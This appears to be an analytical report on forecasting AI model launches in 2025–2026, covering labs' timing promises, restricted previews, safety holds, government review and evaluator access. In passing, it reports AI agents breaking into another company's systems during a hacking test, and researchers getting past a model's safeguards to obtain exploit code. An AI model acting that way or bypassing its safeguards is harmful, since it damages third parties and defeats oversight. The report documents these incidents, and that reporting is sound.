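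GPT-5's promised window of "months" from February was so vague that almost any launch in 2025 would have met it. In the April post, Altman said the model was "a few months" away, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* gives two of his reasons. Combining everything into one system was harder than expected, and OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), is dated 7 August. By the April promise, GPT-5 was 34 days late if "a few months" means three, but early if it means five.

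o3-pro is a clearer miss. When o3 launched, OpenAI expected the Pro version "in a few weeks with full tool support", as Siegal reported for the technology site BGR. It took nearly eight weeks. The tool support was not quite full either, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that o3-pro could search the web and run code but could not generate images. The delay is a little surprising, since o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, which was already on sale.

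The headline figure depends on how "weeks" is read, which matters to a trader whose contract has an exact deadline. If "weeks" can mean up to eight weeks, o3-pro just made its window and labs kept five of seven promises (71%). If it means two weeks at most, GPT-4.5 missed by a day and the figure drops to three of seven (43%).

Some of the best-known broken promises are missing from the table. In June 2024 Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Opus would come out later that year. In April 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that subscribers would get Grok 3.5 the following week. Neither model came out under that name. People tend to remember broken promises like these more than kept ones. In February 2025, for example, Musk said that Grok 3 would be out in one to two weeks, as ForkLog reported, and xAI released it within days. With all three cases added to the table, labs kept five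 of ten promises, and three of the ten models never launched under the promised name. In the table alone, one model in seven (14%, with an interval from 3% to 51%) never launched under the promised name.

Two other cases from 2025 don't show whether promised launch dates are reliable. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth that April without giving a launch date, so there is no promise to check. OpenAI released its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 5 August. In March, Altman had promised one in the "coming months", a window as hard to miss as the first one for GPT-5.

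A promised model is more likely never to launch once its window has passed, because the comparison no longer includes models that launched on time. Three of the seven models missed their windows. o3 and o3-pro launched within 30 days of the window's end, and Gemini 3.5 Pro never launched. The share that never launched is therefore one in seven among all the models, but one in three among those that missed their windows. Adding the three remembered cases changes these shares to three in ten and three in five. The exact figures mean little with so few models, but the share must be higher after a missed window whenever some promised models never launch and others launch on time.

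### Does the wording matter?

The eight promises offer some support for trusting shorter windows, such as "coming days", over longer ones, such as "this year". They provide no evidence on whether labs stick to exact launch dates.

| Wording | Promises | Launched within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0 | No cases |
| "Coming days" | 1 | 1 |
| "Weeks", in any form | 4 | 3 |
| "Next month" | 1 | 0 |
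| "Early" in a year | 1 | 0 |
| "Months" | 1 | Cannot be judged |

Labs kept four of the five promises of days or weeks, but neither of the two longer promises that had a usable deadline. This difference could be luck, because even if wording had no effect, both longer promises would be among the three misses about one time in seven. The remembered cases are mixed. Musk kept a promise of one to two weeks but broke one of "next week", and Anthropic broke a promise of "later this year".

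The four models promised in "weeks" took 9, 12, 15 and 55 days to launch, a median of about two weeks, which gives a rough idea of what labs mean by the word. Only two would have launched in time for a contract that expired 14 days after the promise. Someone who reads "in the coming weeks" and buys a two-week contract at 80 cents is therefore paying a lot, unless other evidence suggests that the launch is close. The figures may also be slightly too low, because the 9 days for Haiku 5.5 are counted from 28 September, and Anthropic had mentioned the model at least once before then. If the earlier statement came with the first model of that generation, on 22 September, the wait was 15 days.

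OpenAI does give exact dates for retiring models. On 29 January 2026 it said it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, and its release notes for that day record the removal. A lab has good reason to commit to a day for a retirement, because switching off an old model doesn't depend on the outcome of a training run and users need time to prepare. The lack of exact launch dates in the sample suggests that labs avoid naming a day until they are almost sure of it. If so, an exact launch date would be strong evidence, but this sample is not enough to test that.

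A promise to launch a model "soon" doesn't help forecast whether it will launch within a short window. OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that it planned to make Astra "available soon", and launched it three days later. Google used the same word for 3.5 Pro on 21 July.

The lack of a date can also mislead forecasters if they take it to mean that a launch is months away. Google gave no timeline for Argon and launched it in 13 days, faster than OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 after promising "weeks". Three months of questions about 3.5 Pro may have made Google reluctant to promise anything. A lab that has just missed a deadline in public has a good reason not to announce its next date, even when it has one.

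Short windows probably seem reliable largely because labs promise them when a model is nearly ready. OpenAI promised Astra "over the coming days" when selected organisations already had it and the launch page was up. Pichai promised 3.5 Pro while Google was still "testing and refining" it. A lab chooses a phrase to match how much work it thinks is left, so the phrase adds little for a forecaster who already knows how far along the model is. Most outsiders don't know that, so the phrase is still useful to them. Even a model built on a finished one can take twice as long as promised, as o3-pro did.

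### Why labs promise models before they are ready

Companies in many industries announce products early, and people in software have long called the ones that never arrive "vaporware". Companies usually announce early to influence someone who is about to make a decision. A customer who expects a better product next month may put off buying a rival's, and an investor may keep shares they would otherwise sell. Early announcements also give customers who build on the product time to plan.

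AI labs have all of these reasons. Developers can often switch from one company's model to another's with little trouble, so a company benefits if a promise keeps them waiting for a few weeks. According to TechTarget, OpenAI previewed o3 one day after Google announced a rival model with some reasoning ability. The public couldn't use o3 until nearly four months after the preview. The timing would fit an effort to keep customers from turning to rivals over Christmas, though it may be a coincidence.

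This motive is strongest for a company that has fallen behind, since its customers have the most reason to leave. According to Search Engine Journal, Pichai said in May 2026 that Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, where a model does many-step programming work by itself. A cynic could conclude that the June date was a bluff to stop developers from moving to Anthropic or OpenAI.

The evidence fits overconfidence better than bluffing. Google was using the model internally, gave it to partners to test and apparently went through several candidates before giving up. If Google had been bluffing, "later this year" would have been a better choice than a deadline only six weeks away, because it would have held customers for longer and taken longer to disprove. Missing a date that close was bound to attract attention. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 6% in the days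 up to 21 July, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Bloomberg's report on the delay may have caused some of that fall.

Comparisons with other industries are of limited use, because a lab can't be sure how good a model will be until it has trained and tested it. A carmaker that announces a new car usually has a working design and may be waiting for a factory. Google still had to find out whether its new training data would make 3.5 Pro better at programming, and the data didn't help. A lab may also discover that it can improve a model more than it expected. Altman delayed GPT-5 partly for this reason, which is unusual and which outsiders could not have predicted.

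Delay also does more damage to an AI model than to most products. A car released three months late is still roughly what people wanted, but an AI model can be overtaken in that time. In the three months after Google missed its June date for 3.5 Pro, it released three more Flash models, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagships. By the end of September, Google's promise was the strongest remaining reason to launch 3.5 Pro. This is a reason to expect labs to abandon overdue models more often than companies in slower industries abandon overdue products. Forecasters have particular reason for caution when a lab has started selling a cheaper model that can do most of the same tasks.

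## Restricted previews and phased rollouts

A restricted preview is weak evidence of when a model will become generally available. Google let a few business customers test Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but never launched it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and launched it the next day.

Labs put at least six general-purpose models into restricted previews in 2026, and four of them launched (67%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 90%). All four launched within about two weeks of entering preview, with a median wait of 13 days. The other two are Gemini 3.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has stayed restricted for more than seven months.

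Labs also build some specialist models only for approved users. Including three of these lowers the share that launched to four of nine (44%, with an interval from 19% to 73%). A launch forecast therefore depends heavily on which kind of preview is under way.

### How long the previews lasted

The waits in the table start from the first announced or reported restricted access. Some outsiders had Astra earlier. OpenAI's launch page quotes the legal software company Harvey on its "early tests" and the trading firm Jane Street on how Astra did on the firm's internal coding benchmarks, so both must have had the model before 3 September. But forecasters rarely learn about private testing until it is over.

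| Model | Restricted access began | Launch | Wait | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | 4 Sept 2026 | 1 day | Rollout finished within days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days | Preview of weeks or months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 Sept 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 days | Preview of weeks or months |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late Oct 2026 | 10 or 11 Nov 2026 | About 14 days | Preview of weeks or months |
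| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Mid-June 2026 | Never | Abandoned after about 107 days | Preview of weeks or months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | None by early Dec | Over 7 months so far | Access stays restricted |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 7 Aug 2026 | None by 5 Nov | At least 90 days | Access stays restricted |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 Sept 2026 | None by early Nov | At least 2 months | Access stays restricted |
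| GPT-Rosalind (biology) | By 8 Sept 2026 | None by 5 Nov | At least 58 days | Access stays restricted |

Of the previews that lasted weeks, GPT-5.6's is the best documented. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the US government's request and planned to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's *Changelog*, its dated list of changes for developers, records the release on 9 July. The models became available that day in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, though Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) said they could take 24 hours to reach everyone.

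The 26 June promise belongs with the eight in the previous section. With it included, labs kept five of eight measurable windows (63%, with an interval from 31% to 86%), and the median wait after a promise of "weeks" was 13 days. It also means that three of the 28 flagship launches, rather than two, are known to have had a time frame for public access (11%, with an interval from 4% to 27%).

OpenAI may even have given an exact date. A thread on its developer forum was titled *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, followed by "Coming July 9", so somebody knew the day beforehand. It is unclear whether the thread was an official statement, and the previous section has no other example of a promised exact launch date to compare it with.

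Waits of 13, 13 and about 14 days are too few to establish a two-week rule, because three cases from two labs could easily fall close together by chance. OpenAI had promised "weeks" and Google gave no timeline for Argon, so neither company seems to have been working to a published schedule.

None of the five models that were still restricted after two weeks had launched by the last date checked. With so few cases, the true launch rate for such models could be as high as 43%. Three of the five are specialist models that the labs may never have meant for the public, so they are weak evidence about a delayed flagship model. OpenAI's o3 is a possible counterexample, because it launched 117 days after its preview in December 2024. It is not in the table because it is unclear how many outsiders could use it before launch.

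### The GPT-6 Astra rollout

On 3 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described Astra as "not yet generally available". The organisations that got it first included security customers. Their early access angered subscribers to ChatGPT's expensive Pro plans, who were used to getting new models on release day, according to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026).

OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, responded the same evening by announcing that paying users would get one reset of their usage limits for every day they went without Astra, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. The next day, Sam Altman publicly apologized and called the rollout "messy".

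| Date | Who had access to Astra |
|---|---|
| 3 Sept | Selected organisations |
| 4 Sept, around midday in California | Pro and Business subscribers, as the rollout reached them |
| 4 Sept, by early evening in California | Plus subscribers too, in parts of ChatGPT |
| 8 Sept | Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to many companies' models |

Hall (2026) reports the midday step, the release to Pro customers, in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Anyone can buy a Pro plan, so this was the launch, and it confirms the 4 September date that the earlier count took from a tracker. Hall adds that OpenAI had also given Pro customers access to other new models before customers on the $20 Plus plan. This time the gap was only a few hours. Altman had announced access for all the paid plans by the time 凤凰网 published its story, when it was still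 the afternoon of 4 September in California.

The complaints may have led OpenAI to give these subscribers access sooner, but they can't have saved much time, because it had already promised access within days. OpenAI also compensated subscribers for each day they waited, and a company that does this probably doesn't expect the wait to be long.

OpenAI gave two reasons for admitting users in stages. Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and a spokesperson told Notebookcheck that computing capacity was a constraint because the model was very large. Limited capacity doesn't usually require a lab to choose users by profession, so the security concern better explains why organisations that could use Astra to fix vulnerabilities got access first.

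Two of OpenAI's own records differ on Astra's availability on 3 September. The *Changelog* lists it as "Released" that day and explains how developers can switch to it, but doesn't mention that most of them couldn't yet. The release notes for ChatGPT users, dated the same day, state that access was limited. In the developer forum's thread *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, people were still asking when they would get Astra through the API (the interface that lets software use a model), and a later post reports that it had arrived.

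The same log can also give dates that are too late. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 23 April 2026, while the log lists the API release on 24 April. GPT-5.5 therefore launched a day before the date in the earlier table. The dates for GPT-5.1 also differ by a day, with 12 November 2025 in the academic calendars and 13 November in the log. For a bet that depends on the exact day, checking who could use the model is safer than relying on a single dated entry.

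AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) came four days after the launch and announced another place for businesses to buy a model that was already on sale. A forecaster who saw only that headline might have dated the launch to 8 September.

Even then, some ChatGPT users did not have Astra. Plus subscribers could use it in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks, but not in the ordinary chat window. Using it there required a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. Free users did not get a GPT-6 model in chat until 8 October, when they got the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Astra had launched by the definition used here, but a forecasting question that required free access would still have been unresolved.

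OpenAI's other recent rollouts were quicker. GPT-5.5 reached subscribers and developers within a day of each other, and GPT-5.6 opened to both on the same day. So once ordinary subscribers start getting an OpenAI model, the remaining paying customers seem to follow within a day or so. There are too few cases to know whether Google or Anthropic would be as quick.

### Why Fable launched and Mythos did not

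Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said at the time that it did not plan to make that model generally available, although the word "Preview" could easily suggest that a launch would follow.

Later versions of Mythos also stayed restricted, but Anthropic added safeguards to the same underlying models and launched them as Fable. Fable 5 probably came out in May or June, and Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In November Anthropic announced the next pair in a single post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5 and 5.1 cost developers $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI later set the same prices for Astra, as Willison pointed out.

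The restriction on Mythos is a lasting division of access. In a delay, everyone waits for the same product until the lab finishes a safety test or installs enough computers. But the public already has the model underlying Mythos, in the form of Fable. Anthropic withholds Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, because of who might use it, and more months of testing would not remove that reason.

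A restricted preview also creates much less commercial pressure to launch than a delay does. OpenAI subscribers complained on the first day that they could not use Astra. Anthropic can sell Fable to everyone while reserving Mythos for approved organisations, so it loses relatively little by never launching Mythos.

When its safeguards were ready, Anthropic put them in Fable and kept restricting each new version of Mythos. This makes it hard to defend the view that the restriction was only a delay while Anthropic finished the safeguards before launching Mythos to everyone. In April, Fable did not exist yet, so it was reasonable to object that any other explanation was guesswork.

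Anthropic could still change its mind. Unusual hacking skills are one reason to restrict a model, and that reason weakens if rivals catch up. On 26 June OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol became available to the public 13 days later, though with its own safeguards. By then the original Mythos Preview was less exceptional, but Anthropic also had less reason to launch it because it had newer models to sell.

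Semafor reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day OpenAI began rolling out Astra. The ban doesn't prevent a public launch, but it gives Anthropic another reason to be careful with the Mythos name.

A forecaster has to decide whether a question is about the underlying model or the product name. The model underlying the later versions of Mythos launched as Fable, so a forecaster asked whether the public would get that model should have said yes. If asked whether Anthropic would sell a model called Mythos to anyone who wanted it, the same forecaster should have said probably not.

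OpenAI divides access in a similar way through Daybreak, its programme for approved security workers. One level, Daybreak Blue, gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work. The other, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval and includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for tasks such as checking whether an attack works. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Cyber on 7 August, four weeks after GPT-5.6 launched, and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The public version came first in both cases, so few people would have mistaken the restricted one for an upcoming flagship.

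Astra's release was harder to interpret because it combined a short rollout with a lasting split in access. Before the launch, OpenAI said that Astra's most powerful hacking abilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported. Ordinary subscribers had a more heavily safeguarded version three days after OpenAI's statement of 1 September, though someone skimming the earlier news might have concluded that Astra itself would stay restricted.

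### Which clues were useful at the time

The table sorts the clues by what happened to the models. It lists only cases where a clue is on record, so a model's absence from a row doesn't mean the clue was missing.

| Clue | Models that launched | Models that did not launch |
|---|---|---|
| The lab gave a time frame for public access | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.5 Pro |
| The lab named the plans or products that would get the model | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | None found |
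| The lab published prices | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind |
| The lab published a model identifier | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind |
| Users had to join a vetting programme | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind |
| The lab already sold an ordinary version | None found | GPT-5.6 Cyber, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |

The best sign of a coming launch was a statement about who would get the model next. OpenAI said Astra would come to four ChatGPT plans, its own API and two outside cloud services "over the coming days". To write that list, the company must already have decided how it would sell the model. For GPT-5.6, it named ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Pichai's promise that Gemini 3.5 Pro would "roll out to everyone" was much less specific and came about a month before business customers began testing the model.

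OpenAI also called the GPT-5.6 preview a "short-term step" and argued that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. It wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards would block too much legitimate work. A preview with a specific question to answer can end once the company has the answer, whereas Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos had no such end point.

A published price strongly suggests that a lab is about to sell a model, but it may sell only to approved customers. On 8 September OpenAI announced prices for GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, and a date when billing would start. The model also had an identifier, the exact name that developers type to request it. Organisations still needed approval for life sciences research, and OpenAI kept this condition for the next version, GPT-6 Rosalind, on 30 October.

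A model identifier by itself is therefore weak evidence of a general release. It shows that the lab has connected the model to its systems so that outsiders can request it, which a restricted preview also requires. It could still help establish that a rumoured model exists.

A vetting programme can also make a public launch look further away than it is. Astra's first users came through Daybreak, which also controls access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, and the public got Astra a day later. The forecast depends on whether approval is a way of choosing the first users or a permanent condition of using the model. OpenAI required separate approval for GPT-5.6 Cyber and gave no date for ending that requirement.

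An ordinary version of the model is probably the most useful warning sign that a restricted version may not be released publicly. For example, the public had no obvious need for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber because it got the ordinary 3.8 Flash the same day. Forecasters didn't have this sign when the first Mythos preview began, because Anthropic launched Fable only later.

Gemini 4 Argon launched with almost none of the encouraging signs, and its restriction to cybersecurity partners made it look rather like Mythos. But Google had just abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro and badly needed a new flagship to sell, so it would have been odd to keep Argon from ordinary customers for long. This reasoning explains Carbon less well, because Argon was already on sale when Carbon's preview began.

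These clues come from only nine models, four of them OpenAI's and four Google's, and the right clues are much easier to pick out once the outcome is known. A forecaster who followed only the explicit statements would have been right about GPT-5.6 and Astra, wrong about Gemini 3.5 Pro, and probably too pessimistic about Argon.

### Public previews and general availability

A public preview counts as a launch because the "preview" label doesn't restrict who can use the model. The label means only that the lab may still change the model, limit how much customers can use it or withdraw it.

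DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that usually lets anyone download its models, released a preview of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and made the model generally available in July, between 62 and 121 days later depending on the exact dates. If the preview was as open as DeepSeek's releases usually are, V4 launched in April and the public did not have to wait until July for access. Counting that gap as a restricted preview would then make such previews look much longer than they are.

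Some public previews never become generally available. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in February 2025 and announced on 14 April, 46 days later, that it would withdraw the preview from its API. A forecaster who counted models as launched only once they lost the preview label would never have counted GPT-4.5.

General availability matters most to businesses, which may not want to build a product on something the lab could change with little warning. It can also bring better terms. OpenAI's Decisions API, which turns text and images into structured answers, went from beta to general availability in 16 days in October 2026. Over that time, OpenAI doubled the number of questions allowed in each request to 400 and added discounts for reusing the same input. Although the API is a service and not a model, the change in label worked the same way, because developers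 could use it from the start.

The phrase "generally available" still needs checking each time, because it doesn't always refer to a launch. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) used it for the actual launch on 9 July, which followed a restricted preview. OpenAI used it for GPT-Rosalind on 8 September, when the model was available only "through the trusted-access program", so GPT-Rosalind had not launched by the definition used here.

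## Safety holds and government review

A lab may delay a model that is otherwise ready because it doesn't yet trust the model's safeguards or because a government wants to test it first. Outsiders seldom learn of these checks while they are under way. When a lab does disclose one, forecasters learn that it must be finished before launch, but usually not how long it will take.

Safety or government checks visibly delayed two flagship launches in 2026, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The US government also forced a third model, Claude Fable 5, off the market three days after its launch. In all three cases, the public got the model within three days of the news that the check was over.

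### How OpenAI held back Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and that it planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. It gave no release date. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration of "their plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

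That statement should have led forecasters to expect a later launch. Suppose a forecaster had given Astra a 50% chance of launching within four weeks if nothing stood in the way. The launch now also depended on OpenAI finishing stronger safeguards. If the forecaster gave that a 60% chance of happening in the same four weeks, and treated the two conditions as independent, the forecast should have dropped to 30%. The 60% would have been a guess, because OpenAI had never put a model at this level before.

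| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | Effect on a forecast for the next few weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out critical capabilities and paused some internal work | Longer wait |
| 18 August | Said publicly that it was pausing some model work | Slightly longer wait |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | None, because outsiders did not know yet |
| 1 September | Rated Astra critical but judged its safeguards sufficient | Much shorter wait |

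The training pause had a different cause, the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its training computers. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, so the pause must have begun before 14 August, several days before the announcement of 18 August.

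The restart was weaker evidence of a coming launch than it might seem, because the larger runs were for future versions of Astra and OpenAI could have launched the existing version without them.

Some coverage in August made the outlook seem worse than it was. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, or acting against its intended goals. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

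In its 1 September post, OpenAI rated Astra critical but said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", so the second condition was met. OpenAI had test results to support this, whereas in August it had mostly listed work it was still doing. In tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

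This clearance was more informative than OpenAI's promise to release Astra "soon". Astra launched three days after the post and 28 days after the first warning. OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's "development and release", but it had never published a planned launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

A pause in training doesn't have to stop launches. On 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 the day before.

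### What the June 2026 executive order allows

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sets up a voluntary process for the US government to test powerful models before their release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, describes the procedure. Government agencies design secret tests of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before wider release.

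Developers can decline to take part in the review, so the executive order does not make every powerful model wait a month. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Hayes, Jolson and colleagues note in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that it contains no penalty for developers who refuse and no power to block a release. When a developer does take part, the government gets at most 30 days, and the lab can continue its own testing during that time.

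Hayes and colleagues warn that the public may wait more than 30 days in total, because the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a selected group outside government, who may then have it to themselves for a while. A forecaster who sees a restricted preview therefore shouldn't automatically add a month for government review, since that review may already be over.

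The 30-day figure was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* gives 1 August as the agencies' deadline for designing the framework. Officials briefed selected companies in the first week of August, but Axios reported that the companies still didn't know how long a review would take. So for most of that summer, labs and officials were settling access case by case.

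### The review that delayed GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government review delaying a launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners, and describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reported that Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI publicly confirmed the request and the delay on 26 June, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*.

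The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched it on 9 July. If the company would otherwise have launched on 26 June, the review delayed the launch by 13 days, less than half the 30 days in the order. In a memo of 25 June, Altman had hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", which was very close to the actual date.

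The review also changed the release itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.

Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would launch that Thursday, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the company made the announcement on X. The words "Coming July 9" on OpenAI's developer forum therefore matched an official date, and the model launched that day. GPT-5.6 is the only case examined here with a promised exact launch date.

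A White House official denied that the administration had cleared anything, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models. This fits the text of the order. But a week earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For a launch forecast, the legal position matters less than whether the lab is waiting for officials, and OpenAI said it was.

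No other launch shows a delay of this kind. OpenAI seems to have chosen to hold Astra back, and reporters attributed Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay to coding. At least 14 of the 28 flagship launches counted earlier came after the order of 2 June. Government review visibly delayed one of those 14 (7%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 31%). This figure would not include undisclosed delays caused by review.

### The launch that the government reversed

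Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a date missing from the earlier table. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for everyone.

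The executive order signed ten days earlier did not create a power to block a release, but the government used a different power. A forecaster who relied on the order's voluntary wording would have underestimated what officials could do.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that much weaker models could do the same, and said every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of what is known about the dispute comes from Anthropic.

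Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and said it stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The public had been able to use the model for three days before losing access for 19 days.

Testing before the launch had not prevented any of this. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. A completed review makes a launch more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will stay satisfied after release, when many more people can try to break the model.

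A withdrawal like this affects forecasting questions differently depending on their wording. A bet on a release by 10 June should have won, because the public could use Fable 5 on 9 June. A bet placed on 13 June that it would be back by the end of the month would have lost by a day. Of the 28 flagship launches, Fable 5's is the only one known to have been reversed this way, a rate of 4% (interval 1% to 18%).

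The directive was also a sign that other labs' models could be delayed. After Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June, forecasters could reasonably have pushed back the expected launch of any rival model with similar hacking capabilities, even before officials approached OpenAI about limiting the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

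Models launched soon after the obstacle to their release was removed. Fable 5 returned one day after the government lifted its controls, GPT-5.6 launched two days after Axios's source confirmed the clearance, and Astra launched three days after OpenAI's post of 1 September. These cases support forecasting a launch within a week, but with only three of them, the interval for the share of models that launch that quickly runs from 44% to 100%. Companies may also wait to announce a clearance until they are ready to launch, which would make these gaps shorter.

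### How long outside evaluators get

Labs often let outside organisations test a model for dangerous abilities before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the access times that labs and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used Claude to compile the list and spot-checked it. The list leaves out the many models with no disclosed times, so the times it includes may not be typical.

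The last column below shows the number of days between the first outside access with a known date and the launch. The GPT-4.5 figure is based on the date that Andrews and Farboodi give.

| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed access or testing time | First access to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | 28 days |
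| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | 3 working days (UK AISI) | 12 days (Apollo) |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 days |

The median gap between evaluators' first access to a model and its launch is 11 days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but only GPT-5's evaluators had the model for about that long before launch. Some evaluators found the time too short to be useful. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

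If forecasters knew the day evaluators received a model, they could expect a launch within about a month. But all seven models in the table launched, so it can't show how often evaluators test a model that is never released. Labs also tend to publish these dates in the system card, the safety report that comes out with a new model, which is too late to help forecast its launch.

Astra was a partial exception, because OpenAI announced its plans for outside testing on 7 August. The launch came 28 days later, equal to the longest gap in the table. This clue may become less useful at Anthropic, because evaluators with continuous access have no arrival date to leak. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

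### Delays in the EU and UK

Regulation can also delay a model in one region after it has launched in another. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the research organisation GovAI compared the European and US availability of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (interval 8% to 15%) and 7% in the UK (5% to 10%).

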